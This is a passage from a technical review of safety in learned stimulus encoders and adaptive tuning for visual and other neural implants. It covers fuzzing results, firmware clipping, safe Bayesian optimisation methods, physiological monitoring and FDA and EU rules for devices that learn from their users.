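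Penalising pulse duration reduced the encoder's charge violations but increased its total-current violations. The earlier toy example has the same trade-off. In that example, brightness depends on amplitude multiplied by the square root of duration, so an encoder that halves the duration has to raise the amplitude by 41 per cent to keep a phosphene equally bright. This lowers the charge by 29 per cent but raises the total current by 41 per cent.

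The rise in charge violations with both penalties is harder to explain. Lower frequencies make phosphenes dimmer in the forward model, and the encoder may have compensated with higher amplitudes. Chance could also play a part, because a second network trained in the same way might have produced different pulses, and Downing and colleagues list only one validation error for each version.

None of the retinal encoders exceeded the limit of 100 active electrodes.

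### Violations by the cortical encoders

The cortical encoders could not break the timing limit, because their pulse duration and frequency are fixed. They had fewer violations of the total-current limit than the retinal encoders, but more violations of the charge and active-electrode limits. The two groups have different limits and numbers of electrodes, so these counts do not show which implant would be safer.

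Downing and colleagues tested three versions of an encoder. The baseline had a validation error of 0.074. The second version was penalised in training for activating neighbouring electrodes and had an error of 0.083. The third was trained on the assumption that active electrodes strengthen each other's effect and had an error of 0.088. Both alternatives activated too many electrodes less often than the baseline did, but neither stayed within all the limits. The researchers also report that models with this kind of interaction between electrodes tended to produce more unsafe amplitudes, even though such models describe the brain more realistically.

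The extended version of the study also examines how far the baseline encoder exceeded the limits for one simulated patient. Stimuli that broke the limits on total current or active electrodes usually did so by a small margin. The encoder's output is capped at 21.76 nanocoulombs per electrode, and most charge violations were at that cap, about 7 per cent over the limit. A slightly lower cap would have prevented all the charge violations, so a large number of them from this encoder is much less alarming than the same number from an encoder with no cap.

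### What ordinary tests missed

Developers normally judge an encoder by its validation error, the average difference between the target and predicted percepts on images not used in training. The original retinal encoder had the lowest validation error of the six but the most violations. Its error may not be strictly comparable with the others', since those encoders were trained on more data, but the low error did not indicate a problem.

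Among the other five networks, those with lower error tended to have fewer total-current violations but more charge violations. A developer who picked the network with the lowest error would therefore have tended to get more charge violations. Five networks are too few to establish a general rule. The frequency penalty reduced both the error and the number of violations, so a developer does not always have to accept more violations to get lower error.

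Checking the limits on ordinary test images would have caught only some violations. Downing and colleagues ran 10,000 unaltered images through the retinal encoder and found some violations, but none of the timing limit, even though the search showed that timing violations were possible. Finding none in 10,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an implant that encoded 20 images per second would specify an impossible pulse roughly every three minutes, assuming its camera images resembled the test images.

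*Stress-Based Assessment of Bio-Inspired Phosphene Vision Encoding* (Lee, 2026) also supports testing safety separately from performance. Lee simulated four encoders under increasingly degraded conditions, using letters and photographs as targets. Accuracy under normal conditions did not predict how an encoder behaved under stress, and a rough indicator of safety burden was only loosely related to accuracy. The encoder that used sparse stimulation kept this burden close to zero while remaining competitive in accuracy. Lee ran each test once and did not measure charge in physical terms, so the results don't show which encoder would be safest in an implant.

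### From a violation to a possible injury

Downing and colleagues ran their tests entirely in simulation. They counted the stimuli that an encoder requested, before any firmware acted on them. In a real implant, the firmware would typically reduce or drop a stimulus that broke a safety limit. The researchers accept that this prevents immediate harm, but point out that it also hides the encoder's fault from its developers.

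The figure of 500,000 also does not show how often a user would encounter a violation in daily life, because the search deliberately concentrated on images likely to cause violations. The paper does not make clear how the researchers counted them, so the number of images involved is uncertain. One image could break both the timing and the charge limit on all 225 electrodes, which would make 450 violations. If the researchers counted each of these, just over 1,100 images could have produced the total. If they counted each limit once per image, they would have needed at least 250,000 images.

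The retinal encoder was originally trained only on handwritten digits, while half of the searches started from photographs. Failures on photographs are therefore less surprising, but they are relevant to patients, whose cameras would record rooms and streets. Shifts, rotations and changes in brightness happen whenever a person moves around. Random changes to individual pixels are less realistic, although a faulty camera might produce something similar.

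The total-current limit may overstate the danger because the formula adds up the amplitudes as if every electrode were active at once. A device that staggered its pulses would deliver less current at any one time.

On the other hand, a stimulus can pass all four checks and still be harmful. Frequency appears only in the timing formula, so an encoder could raise it from 20 to 200 pulses per second, with 0.45 milliseconds per phase, without failing any check. This would deliver ten times as much charge per day, which Li and colleagues' data link to damage. A check on total charge would be easy to add to the search, but someone would first have to set a limit.

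A single example from the search is enough to prove that an encoder can exceed a limit, but finding none does not prove that it never will. A mathematical bound on the outputs, such as the maximum charge built into the cortical encoder, can guarantee that the encoder stays within one limit at a time.

### Whether user feedback caused the violations

Downing and colleagues write that training the retinal encoder combined image reconstruction with human-in-the-loop feedback. In the original method, however, Granley and colleagues trained the network's weights on simulated percepts alone. People's choices changed only the 13 patient parameters, both in that study and in Schoinas and colleagues' experiment with students. The original method therefore does not support the conclusion that people's preferences trained the network to specify excessive pulses. Downing and colleagues also credit the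 Schoinas experiment as a source of the penalised encoders, but Schoinas and colleagues describe no such penalties.

Downing and colleagues seem to have tested the original network before any tuning. They list its validation error as 0.0500, which matches the 0.05 that Granley and colleagues reported for the network when it received the correct patient parameters. If so, the mention of human feedback is probably a loose description of the whole method. If Downing's group did retrain the weights on people's choices, neither version of the study explains how.

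Assuming they did not, the network tends to request over-limit pulses because its training objective had no term for charge and the forward model accepted pulses of any length. The baseline cortical encoder supports this explanation, because it learned only from reconstruction error, without human feedback, and still exceeded the limits. Better answers from users would not have corrected any of these networks' weights.

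Feedback could still make matters worse if a user's choices moved the patient parameters towards higher amplitudes. Downing and colleagues altered only the images and averaged their results over three simulated users, so they did not test most of the range of patient parameters.

A direct test would run the search twice with the same weights and images, once with the patient parameters from before a user's comparisons and once with those from after. More violations in the second run would show that the user's choices had contributed. Researchers could also let the search alter the patient parameters together with the images, to look for the most harmful stimulus that any series of answers could lead to, including answers that no simulated patient would give.

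## Keeping the search within limits the user cannot check

Fuzzing can show a developer that an encoder requests harmful stimuli, but stopping an implant from delivering them requires safeguards in the implant, the encoder or the search. Safeguards in each place rely on different information, so they catch different harms.

### Firmware that changes the stimulus

Downing and colleagues note that an implant's firmware can clip an over-limit stimulus to a permitted value, rescale it or drop it. This prevents harm that depends on a number the device can calculate, such as charge per phase or total current. It works even if the encoder is badly trained and the user likes its output.

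Clipping also changes what the user judges, because the user sees a different phosphene from the one the encoder's request would have produced. If an encoder requests 1 milliampere for 0.8 milliseconds per phase, the charge is 0.8 microcoulombs, which exceeds the limit of 0.628 microcoulombs that Downing and colleagues used for the retina. An implant with that limit could meet it by lowering the current to 0.785 milliamperes or by shortening each phase to 0.628 milliseconds. In Granley and colleagues' forward model, the lower current would shrink the phosphene's area by about a fifth and reduce the part of its brightness that depends on amplitude by 10 to 14 per cent. The shorter pulse would not change size or brightness but would increase the elongation by 2 to 12 per cent.

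Suppose the user prefers this stimulus to one of 0.4 microcoulombs. If the system logs only requests, it records a preference for 0.8 microcoulombs, although the user saw the effect of 0.628. Assume the preference model works directly on charge, with a length scale of 0.2 microcoulombs and the same starting uncertainty as in the earlier spinal cord example. The wrong entry then raises the expected score of a 1-microcoulomb pulse by 0.29, instead of the 0.09 that the correct entry would add. The search is then more likely to request pulses far above the limit, which the firmware will clip again.

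Above the limit, the user's answers carry no information, because requests for 0.8 and 1.2 microcoulombs with the same pulse duration can both reach the tissue as 0.628, leaving the user to guess between identical stimuli. After enough guesses, the estimated preference function is flat above the limit and does not steer the search back to permitted values. This is harmless while the limit stays in place, but it becomes a problem if a clinic moves the learned settings to a device with a higher limit, or if an engineer fits a new forward model to the logged requests. That model would predict that 0.8 microcoulombs produces only the brightness of 0.628, so an encoder trained with it would request even more charge to reach the same target.

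Logging the delivered stimulus corrects these errors. The implant can report what it delivered, or the tuning software can apply the firmware's clipping rule before updating the preference model.

The correction is more complicated in Granley and colleagues' method, because the search scores patient parameters instead of stimuli. A user's preference for one set of parameters is real for that device, even with clipping. But the firmware may clip the stimulus for a bright "8" and not the one for a thin "1", so the user may not prefer the same parameters for both images. The log would have to show which comparisons involved clipping, and the software could then repeat them with another image.

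Dropping the stimulus gives the search a clearer signal because the user sees nothing and prefers the other option, so the search learns to avoid the request. In daily use, though, every dropped stimulus leaves a gap in the user's vision. Rescaling keeps the proportions of the pattern but can erase part of it. If an encoder requests 9 milliamperes in total and the limit is 6, the firmware cuts every amplitude by a third. An electrode with a threshold of 120 microamperes then receives 100 instead of 150, and its phosphene disappears.

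Firmware cannot prevent harm that occurs within its limits, such as from too much charge per day. An electrode running at 0.628 microcoulombs and 20 pulses per second for 16 hours would deliver about 0.72 coulombs, counting one phase of each pulse. That is close to the median for damaging settings in Li and colleagues' animal data, which exclude the retina. Firmware could cap the daily total, but it would then have to dim or stop the user's vision when the total reached the cap.

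### Bounds and penalties in the encoder

Engineers can also prevent an encoder from specifying too much charge, most simply by restricting the range of its outputs. Charge is the product of current and duration, so capping each separately rules out some pulses that are within the charge limit. To guarantee at most 0.628 microcoulombs with currents up to 1 milliampere, an engineer has to cap every phase at 0.628 milliseconds. This excludes 0.2 milliamperes for 3 milliseconds, which delivers only 0.6 microcoulombs. If the network instead outputs charge and duration, the software can divide charge by duration to get the current. The cap on charge then holds for every image, including untested ones. The design still needs a cap on current, because a very short pulse could otherwise require a very high current.

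The limits themselves have to be safe settings, because searches tend to go there. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* simulated searches with effects of the size typical in neurology and psychiatry. Standard methods did poorly when the effects were small because they tested the edges of the permitted range too often. A Gaussian process has data on only one side of an edge, so its uncertainty is high there, and a search rule that favours uncertain settings keeps testing them. For a stimulator, one of those edges is the highest permitted current. The problem grows with the number of parameters. With 13 parameters, three quarters of all combinations have at least one value in the top or bottom 5 per cent of its range.

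The same study points out that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure or disturb movement and thinking, and that patients differ in their sensitivity. The same caps for everyone may therefore be too high for some patients and needlessly low for others.

A penalty during training leaves the range open but makes excess charge costly. For example, the encoder could minimise

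d(t, p) + λ × (charge above the limit)²

where d(t, p) is the difference between the target and the predicted percept, and λ determines how much the penalty counts. A squared penalty reduces violations but does not rule them out, because a tiny excess costs almost nothing. Suppose that, around the limit, each extra microcoulomb would reduce the error by 0.2. The encoder then settles at 0.1/λ microcoulombs above the limit, which is 0.1 if λ is 1 and 0.01 if λ is 10. Training also averages the penalty over all images, so a large excess on a rare image may hardly affect the total. The penalised encoders that Downing and colleagues tested did still exceed some limits.

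Küçükoğlu, who led the study that adjusted a cortical implant from one man's ratings, also led *End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision*, in which an encoder learned to set amplitude, pulse duration and frequency within safe limits. A simulator then predicted the size and brightness of the phosphenes and how they changed over time. Training required the phosphenes to be interpretable and to contain enough information to reconstruct the original image. The experiments used realistic videos of navigation.

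They found that the encoder reconstructed images as well within the safe limits as without them, and that its phosphene images were consistently more meaningful. This is plausible when several stimuli produce similar percepts, because the encoder can then pick one that uses less charge without reducing image quality. The limits may also keep the encoder from using extreme stimuli whose effects the simulator predicts poorly. They would probably reduce image quality more for a person with dim phosphenes, because the encoder could not raise the charge to compensate.

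*Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* explains that this kind of training relies on a second network, the decoder, to measure how useful the simulated vision is. Reconstruction is also a lenient test, because a decoder can learn to reconstruct images from patterns that mean nothing to a person. Training the system to produce interpretable phosphenes reduces this problem, but only users can confirm that they see as well with the limits as without them.

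Bounds and penalties cover any harm that an engineer can write as a function of the stimulus, but they cannot cover a limit that nobody knows in advance, such as the current at which a particular patient's leg will jerk.

### A cautious search

Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to learn such a limit during the search. It uses one Gaussian process for the score, as before, and a second for a safety margin, which is zero or higher for safe settings. Each trial then has to provide both a score and a margin.

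SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known method of this kind. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* builds on it to tune robots, which can damage themselves and their surroundings when a trial fails. SafeOpt tries a setting only if

μ − β × σ ≥ 0

where μ is the predicted margin, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and β is a multiplier chosen in advance. In other words, even a pessimistic estimate of the margin has to be safe.

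Suppose a clinician starts at 100 microamperes, a current known to be safe, and measures a margin of 1.5. For untested currents, the model begins with an expected margin of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its length scale is 50 microamperes. With β at 2, SafeOpt can test currents up to 133 microamperes. At that current, the correlation with the tested current is 0.8, so the predicted margin is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, which makes the pessimistic estimate zero. If the measured margin at 133 microamperes is also large, the permitted range grows again.

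Steps this small suit an implant, but in a search with many settings they allow only a tiny change to each one when all of them change together. SafeOpt's first step in the example is two thirds of a length scale, which limits the combined distance across all settings. If 13 settings change equally, each moves by less than a fifth of its length scale.

The step to 133 microamperes is safe only if the margin changes as gradually as the kernel assumes. Muscle activity may increase gradually with current and give some warning, but a seizure may start abruptly, so a calm recording at 100 microamperes might not show that the danger begins at 120.

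Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, tested SafeOpt on simulated problems. When they gave it the correct kernel, it had few failures but found no better settings than random search did. Nobody knows the correct kernel for a real patient, and for standard test functions they also had to choose the kernel's parameters by rule of thumb. On those functions, SafeOpt sometimes got stuck near its starting point and had more failures.

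### An optimistic search in one patient

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* introduces HDSafeBO, a method for problems in which SafeOpt barely moves. HDSafeBO reverses the sign in the rule and tries a setting if

μ + β × σ ≥ 0

If a setting has a predicted margin of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and β is 0.5, the optimistic estimate is −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05. HDSafeBO may therefore try the setting even though it is predicted to be unsafe. The probability that it is safe is Φ(−0.05 / 0.2), or about 40 per cent. SafeOpt would reject it because the pessimistic estimate is negative, at −0.15.

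A larger multiplier makes SafeOpt stricter and HDSafeBO more permissive. The table shows the lowest probability of safety that each rule accepts, assuming the model is correct.

| β | SafeOpt | HDSafeBO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |

HDSafeBO's developers prove that a user can choose the minimum probability and calculate β from it. A minimum above 50 per cent makes β negative, which makes the rule cautious. In their experiments, however, they set β to 2, so the rule guaranteed a minimum probability of only about 2 per cent.

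The optimistic rule alone would let the search jump to any setting. In the example with 100 microamperes, the expected margin at a distant current is 0 and the optimistic estimate is 2, so HDSafeBO could test that current immediately. To limit such jumps, HDSafeBO searches only within a region around the best setting so far, as the search in Küçükoğlu and colleagues' rating study does. HDSafeBO also requires that setting to have been safe, and counts unsafe trials towards shrinking the region.

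This local search may provide much of the protection. The developers tested multipliers from 0 to 16 on a simulated hand that had to turn a bottle upright, and the results were similar throughout, even at 16, where the rule excludes almost nothing. But when they removed the rule entirely, the search made more unsafe choices early on. In another simulation, with 1,000 settings, 81 per cent of HDSafeBO's trials were safe, compared with 77 or 78 per cent for five other methods. SafeOpt could not leave its starting points.

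The test in a paralysed patient with a spinal cord stimulator went much better than a 2 per cent guarantee would suggest. After the 132 starting trials, the team ran 504 more over a month, with the algorithm choosing 441 and a therapist choosing the rest. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight target muscles. It was calculated as the target muscle's recorded response divided by one plus the sum of the other muscles' responses. The patient and the therapists rated three of the algorithm's settings, less than 1 per cent, as unsafe. Those three caused large leg movements but no pain or physical damage.

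The optimistic rule only partly explains this result. The researchers allowed only electrode arrangements that fitted clinical experience, and therapists supervised every trial. The researchers warn that HDSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a problem nobody has explored. They also report no results from another search method in the same patient, so it is unclear whether a cautious rule would have avoided the three unsafe settings or found equally good ones.

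The safety scores were human judgements too. A therapist can see a leg jerk and a patient can report pain, but neither can see metal dissolving from an electrode or neurons dying beside it, so a Gaussian process trained on their scores predicts only what they will call safe. The reports of pain may also have been incomplete, because many people with paralysed legs have reduced feeling in them. Each stimulus consisted of only eight pulses, far fewer than a patient would receive in hours of daily use.

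Using a measurement instead of the scores would not necessarily have protected against more kinds of harm. In a simulation of the same task, the researchers based the safety margin on the strongest activation of any muscle. This is more objective than a rating, but it covers the same harm, excessive movement.

### Letting users report a crash

Menn and colleagues add an alarm to preference learning instead of a second model. The user says which of two trials was better and can also mark either as a crash, meaning any behaviour the user does not want. The software then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that did not crash. If ten earlier trials went well and the next one crashes, the model records ten defeats instead of one. The kernel spreads these defeats to similar settings, so the search moves away from them.

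Menn and colleagues tested this on simulated problems in which about half of the possible settings led to a crash. Crashes per trial fell by 63 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.11, when each new setting was compared with the best one so far. They fell by 50 per cent when each setting was compared with the previous one, and by 33 per cent when both settings in the comparison were new. The search also found slightly better settings.

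The hardware tests used robots. Three people each tuned a small quadcopter's backflip in 15 trials and had two or three crashes. In another task, a motor that had to swing a pendulum upright failed in 4 of 20 trials with crash reports and 8 of 20 without them. After the researchers added a weight, the figures were 6 and 8. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, though they agree with the simulations.

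An implant user could report a crash after feeling pain or dizziness, or after seeing a phosphene that lingers when the pulses stop. The model would treat a mild twitch and a seizure alike, since it ranks both below every acceptable setting. The method also cannot guarantee safety, because the search has to cause some crashes to learn where they occur. That is tolerable for a robot, but Menn and colleagues limit their definition of a crash to failures from which the system can recover, and neurons killed by stimulation do not recover. Crash reports therefore suit effects that are unpleasant but temporary, and they miss any harm the user does not feel.

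The firmware could also report crashes, though Menn and colleagues did not test this. If a requested setting exceeded the charge limit, the device would withhold the pulse, and the software would record that the setting had lost to every permitted one. The search would learn to stay below the limit without delivering any over-limit pulses, and clipping would no longer create false wins. But the search would learn only about limits already in the firmware.

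### Measurements that do not depend on the user

Electrical and neural recordings can reveal some changes that the user and the clinician would both miss. The table lists four such recordings that a device could make, depending on its hardware.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Impedance, the voltage needed for a given current | A broken wire, a short circuit, or scar tissue around the electrode | Dead neurons, because the tissue still conducts |
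| Voltage left on the electrode after a pulse | Charge that the second phase did not remove | Injury from pulses that are balanced but too large |
| Brain activity after the pulses stop | After-discharges that may grow into a seizure | Slow damage, and activity far from the recording electrodes |
| Neural response to a fixed test pulse | Neurons that have become less excitable or died | Which of these has happened |

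Impedance also shows whether the device can deliver the current the encoder requests. If the tissue is treated as a simple resistance of 20 kilohms, a current of 677 microamperes needs about 13.5 volts. An implant that can supply only 10 volts delivers 500 microamperes, so the user is again responding to a different stimulus from the one in the log. This can happen without any clipping by the firmware, so the software needs the impedance measurement to correct for it and cannot rely on the clipping rule.

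An impedance reading depends on the electrode and everything the current passes through, so it does not measure the health of the nearest cells alone. It may also change because of harmless fluid or scarring. Impedance is therefore a better test for faulty hardware than for injured tissue.

Recordings of brain activity offer the most direct protection against seizures. An implant could stop stimulating as soon as it detected an after-discharge, even if the user noticed nothing. The search could then treat that stimulation setting as a crash, but this would not prevent the first after-discharge.

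A fixed test pulse could help detect slower changes. The device might deliver it every morning and record the response. A steady decline over several weeks would justify lower settings or a visit to the clinic, even if the user's percepts had barely changed. A single weak response would mean little, because the state of the brain also affects the response, as the *Neuron* study showed. Averaging 100 pulses would reduce random variation to a tenth, but would not remove the effects of sleepiness or medication if they lasted throughout the test. A worn electrode could cause the same decline as a loss of neurons.

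Researchers who put such measurements into a learning loop have mostly used them to track benefit instead of harm. In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) adjusted the frequency and amplitude of stimulation in a computer model of the brain regions involved in Parkinson's disease. Their algorithm used beta activity as feedback, without patient ratings. It typically settled on a frequency and amplitude in less than two minutes, and it suppressed beta activity better than neural-network controllers while using less power. Using less power is probably good for the tissue, but beta activity is a sign of symptoms and would not show whether the contact was injuring the cells next to it.

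Researchers have a stronger reason to avoid ratings in psychiatric uses of deep brain stimulation, because self-reports are noisy and weeks may pass between setting changes. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, propose measuring how strongly the stimulation engages the intended brain circuit, so that clinicians could test a setting within seconds or minutes. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* tested a similar approach that chose the amplitude from reaction times in six rats. In every rat, the search settled on an amplitude above zero that shortened reaction times, and the amplitudes were similar to those found by systematically testing the whole range.

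A rat's reaction time is an objective measure, but it is no better than a subjective rating at revealing corrosion or gradual cell loss, so the device would still need to enforce a limit on the stimulus.

Signs of tissue damage would also appear too late to guide individual trials. A search moves to its next setting within seconds or days, but damage may take months to affect a recording, and by then the user may have tried hundreds of settings. The recordings are therefore more useful for deciding when to stop than for scoring each trial. Before the search begins, a clinician could specify how far the response to the test pulse may fall before the device returns to its earlier settings. Choosing that threshold well would require studies comparing long-term recordings with the condition of the tissue around the same electrodes.

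## Approval and responsibility for devices that learn from their users

A charge limit or a stopping rule protects an implant user only if someone sets it, tests it and keeps it in force when the software changes. Regulators approve a device based on evidence about the stimuli it can deliver, but a device that learns from its user may deliver different stimuli a year later. How much new evidence the manufacturer should provide depends on which part of the device has changed.

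### Settings, parameters and weights

Suppose a retinal implant uses an encoder like that of Granley and colleagues, and its user recalibrates it by comparing percepts. This could lead to three kinds of change.

| Change | What stays fixed | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The user switches between stored programs | Every program | Each program is safe and useful |
| The search tunes the 13 patient parameters | The encoder's weights and the safety limits | No combination of parameters and image leads to an unsafe stimulus, and tuning usually helps |
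| The manufacturer retrains the encoder | The safety limits | The new network passes the same tests, and existing users still see well with it |

Tuning is much harder to check than switching between programs. Even if each parameter could take only three values, there would be about 1.6 million combinations, each with its own stimulus for every image. The manufacturer can't test them all, so it needs a cap on charge that holds for every output, and stress tests for the limits that no cap covers.

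Retraining the encoder can also undo a user's earlier tuning, because the new encoder may respond differently to the same parameters. The user could then see worse after an update without having changed anything. The manufacturer would have to test the new encoder with users' existing parameter values or ask everyone to recalibrate.

### Planned changes under US law

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that affects the safety or effectiveness of an approved implant. Under a law from December 2022 (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4), the manufacturer can make such a change without applying again if it is described in a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has approved. The FDA may require performance standards for these changes, labelling that reflects them, and notification if the device does not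 work as intended.

The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. If an encoder specifies dangerous pulses, the manufacturer therefore could not win approval for it by promising to retrain it later.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. For the visual implant, the change might be yearly retraining of the encoder on users' answers, with the same architecture and charge cap. The methods would include pass marks for percept quality and safety violations, and a way to restore the old encoder. The assessment of effects would have to consider updates that help most users but worsen vision for those with very elongated phosphenes.

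Raising the charge cap would be a poor candidate for such a plan, because software tests can show that an encoder stays within a new cap but not that the retina tolerates the higher charge.

The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, which the 2025 version replaced, covered both updates that software makes automatically and those that people review first. If a manufacturer departed from its plan, for example by releasing a network that had missed its performance targets, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. The FDA also encouraged implant makers to discuss their plans with it early. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current version also explains when a change still needs a new application.

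Tuning the patient parameters may not need a plan. If the manufacturer presents the search as a feature of the original device, with fixed ranges, a new set of values is arguably just a setting, like those a clinician programs. But the FDA could regard each tuned encoder as an automatic update to an AI model. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this before applying.

Some visual implants may not qualify for a plan. The 2025 guidance applies to three routes to market, but the Argus II reached US patients in 2013 through a fourth, the humanitarian device exemption for rare conditions. A manufacturer using that route would probably have to seek approval for each significant change.

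The FDA is still working out how to supervise automatic updates. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI for mental health, FDA medical officer Guerrieri (2025) asked what guardrails should define the range of updates a device may make by itself. Guerrieri also described draft guidance that would have manufacturers monitor AI-enabled devices after sale, because their performance can change in ways that are hard to spot. That guidance was still a draft in April 2026, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* (2026). For a visual implant, manufacturers would need to track more than how well users see.

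### Devices that respond to bodily signals

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose. Recalibrating a visual implant from a user's choices between pairs of phosphenes probably falls outside this definition, because those choices are not sensor readings. An implant that tuned itself from recordings of the visual cortex would be more likely to qualify. The guidance is not binding, makes no specific recommendations about machine learning, and warns that implanted stimulators may raise further issues, such as the effects of long-term use.

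Much of the FDA's advice would suit the visual implant anyway. The agency recommends limiting the energy a device delivers at any moment, the total it delivers over time, and how fast the energy can change. It also recommends a safe fallback mode for faults and a log of user inputs, mode changes and clinicians' interventions. It advises manufacturers to expect people to trust automation too much and check it less often.

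A device that keeps a bodily measurement steady can hide a patient's decline, because the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. This risk applies particularly to devices that learn from preferences. Suppose neurons near an electrode are dying and the user's threshold is rising. The phosphene would normally fade, and the user might visit the clinic, but a monthly recalibration could raise the current each time until the phosphene looked as bright as before. The user would notice nothing, and the extra charge might speed up the damage. The device should therefore report a steady rise in the current needed for the same brightness, even if the user is satisfied.

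### What the adaptive deep brain stimulation approval allows

On 20 February 2025 the FDA approved a deep brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease that its manufacturer, Medtronic (2025), describes as adjusting itself to brain activity in real time. The software for this was already installed but disabled in two of the company's implants, so existing patients could get it without further surgery.

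According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the device changes only the amplitude. It measures brain activity between 8 and 30 Hz near the electrode. In one mode, it raises the amplitude when this signal is above a threshold and lowers it when the signal is below. The other mode has two thresholds and holds the amplitude steady while the signal is between them. The clinician sets the thresholds, the speed of change, and the highest and lowest amplitude. The patient can pause the adaptive mode, which returns the device to a fixed level the clinician has programmed.

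The charge is easy to bound when only the clinician can set the pulse duration. Clinicians can set the upper limit on amplitude no higher than 25.5 milliamperes. At the usual 60 microseconds, that amplitude gives a charge density of 25.5 microcoulombs per square centimetre on a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, below the regulatory limit of 30 that Li and colleagues cite. If the software could also lengthen the pulses to 90 microseconds, the charge density could reach 38.

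The device adapts but does not learn, because its thresholds and rules stay the same until a clinician changes them. Its approval is therefore a precedent for software that chooses among approved settings, but not for a search that tunes its own parameters or for a retrained encoder.

Medtronic did not need new animal studies, because the electrodes, brain targets and therapy had not changed. The maker of a visual implant could likewise rely on earlier tissue studies only if the new encoder stayed within the charges, pulse rates and daily totals those studies covered.

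The main evidence was the ADAPT-PD trial, which enrolled 85 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. The researchers first adjusted the adaptive modes for up to two months. Participants then spent about 30 days on each mode they found acceptable and recorded their symptoms in a diary. The main measure was how long they moved well each day without troublesome involuntary movements.

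| | Single threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 35 | 40 |
| Lost less than two hours of good time a day | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Same, including people who found the mode unacceptable | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Average change in good time | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |

The two-hour margin is generous, since the FDA considers a gain of one hour a day clinically significant. During its review, the FDA also found a statistical flaw in the original definition of success. The new definition was written after the data were collected, so the result could not be formally tested. Participants knew when they were receiving adaptive stimulation, so their expectations may have improved the results.

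During the adjustment phase, 39 of 70 people had side effects or other problems related to stimulation, compared with 17 of 60 in the evaluation phase. Many of these problems were probably mild, because the researchers counted any reprogramming prompted by a participant's observations. Still, the FDA concluded that patients need regular follow-up and prompt access to extra visits, especially in the first two months. A visual implant that recalibrated every month might put its users through repeated adjustment phases.

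Of the 40 people who tried the two-threshold mode, 28 preferred it to their earlier treatment. The FDA considered these preferences alongside diaries and reports of harm. For evidence about the electrodes and the therapy itself, it relied on earlier approvals. The trial did not examine the tissue around the electrodes.

### Standards for implants and European rules

ISO 14708-3, the international standard for implanted nerve stimulators, builds on ISO 14708-1, a general standard for powered implants which limits an implant's outer surface to two degrees above body temperature. For a learned encoder, the manufacturer should measure heating at the highest output the software can request, because normal images may never produce that output. For automatic control, the FDA's guidance refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, which covers fallback modes and the logging of control variables. These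 standards predate learned encoders for retinal implants, so meeting them would not show that a preference-based search is safe.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts implants like this in its highest risk class. A notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to certify devices, must assess the implant before sale and approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance. The manufacturer must also collect safety data throughout the implant's life and update its safety report at least once a year. Under these rules, the notified body could certify tuning within fixed ranges as part of the original device, but a retrained encoder would probably need further assessment.

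The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for AI in products that need this kind of outside assessment. It treats such AI as high-risk and requires human oversight, automatic logs and, for systems that keep learning, protection against harmful feedback loops. Like the US law, it lets the provider describe future changes in advance so that they do not count as substantial modifications, which need a new assessment. For the visual implant, the technical file would have to describe the range of the tuning and any planned retraining.

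As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for an implant whose effects on tissue may take years to appear.

### Recalibrating at home

Patients already adjust some devices at home. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study set the amplitude of their spinal cord stimulators with a remote control, and people with the adaptive brain stimulator can pause it. Home recalibration of a visual implant would go further, because software would use the person's answers to change the stimulus for every image.

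Clinic time is one reason to allow devices to learn from their users. *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) describes a trial of stimulation timed to individual steps in five people with Parkinson's disease. Finding good settings took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each, or 32 hours per person. Few clinics could offer that to every user, and a blind person may depend on someone else to get there. Users also know best whether a setting helps them find a cup in their own kitchen, and they have a reasonable claim to change how they see without asking permission each time.

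A clinician in the room could respond to a seizure, examine the eye, interpret recordings and refuse to raise the current, though they could not see tissue damage either. In the trial of step-timed stimulation, some settings caused side effects that stopped when the team went back to the usual settings. A home system would need a single button that restores the usual settings. The case for home recalibration is stronger for retinal implants than for implants in the visual cortex, where a new setting might start a seizure while the user is alone.

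The limits have to be measured from the last clinical check, not the last recalibration. If the software may raise the charge by up to 20 per cent at each recalibration, a user who starts at 0.2 microcoulombs per phase could reach about 0.6 after six recalibrations. If the limit were instead 20 per cent above the level at the last check, the charge could not exceed 0.24 without a clinician's review.

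Within such a range, users could recalibrate as often as they liked. The device would send the clinic its impedance readings, perceptual thresholds and total charge per day, and a clinician would review any steady rise. This could replace some visits but not all, because the user would still need regular retinal scans.

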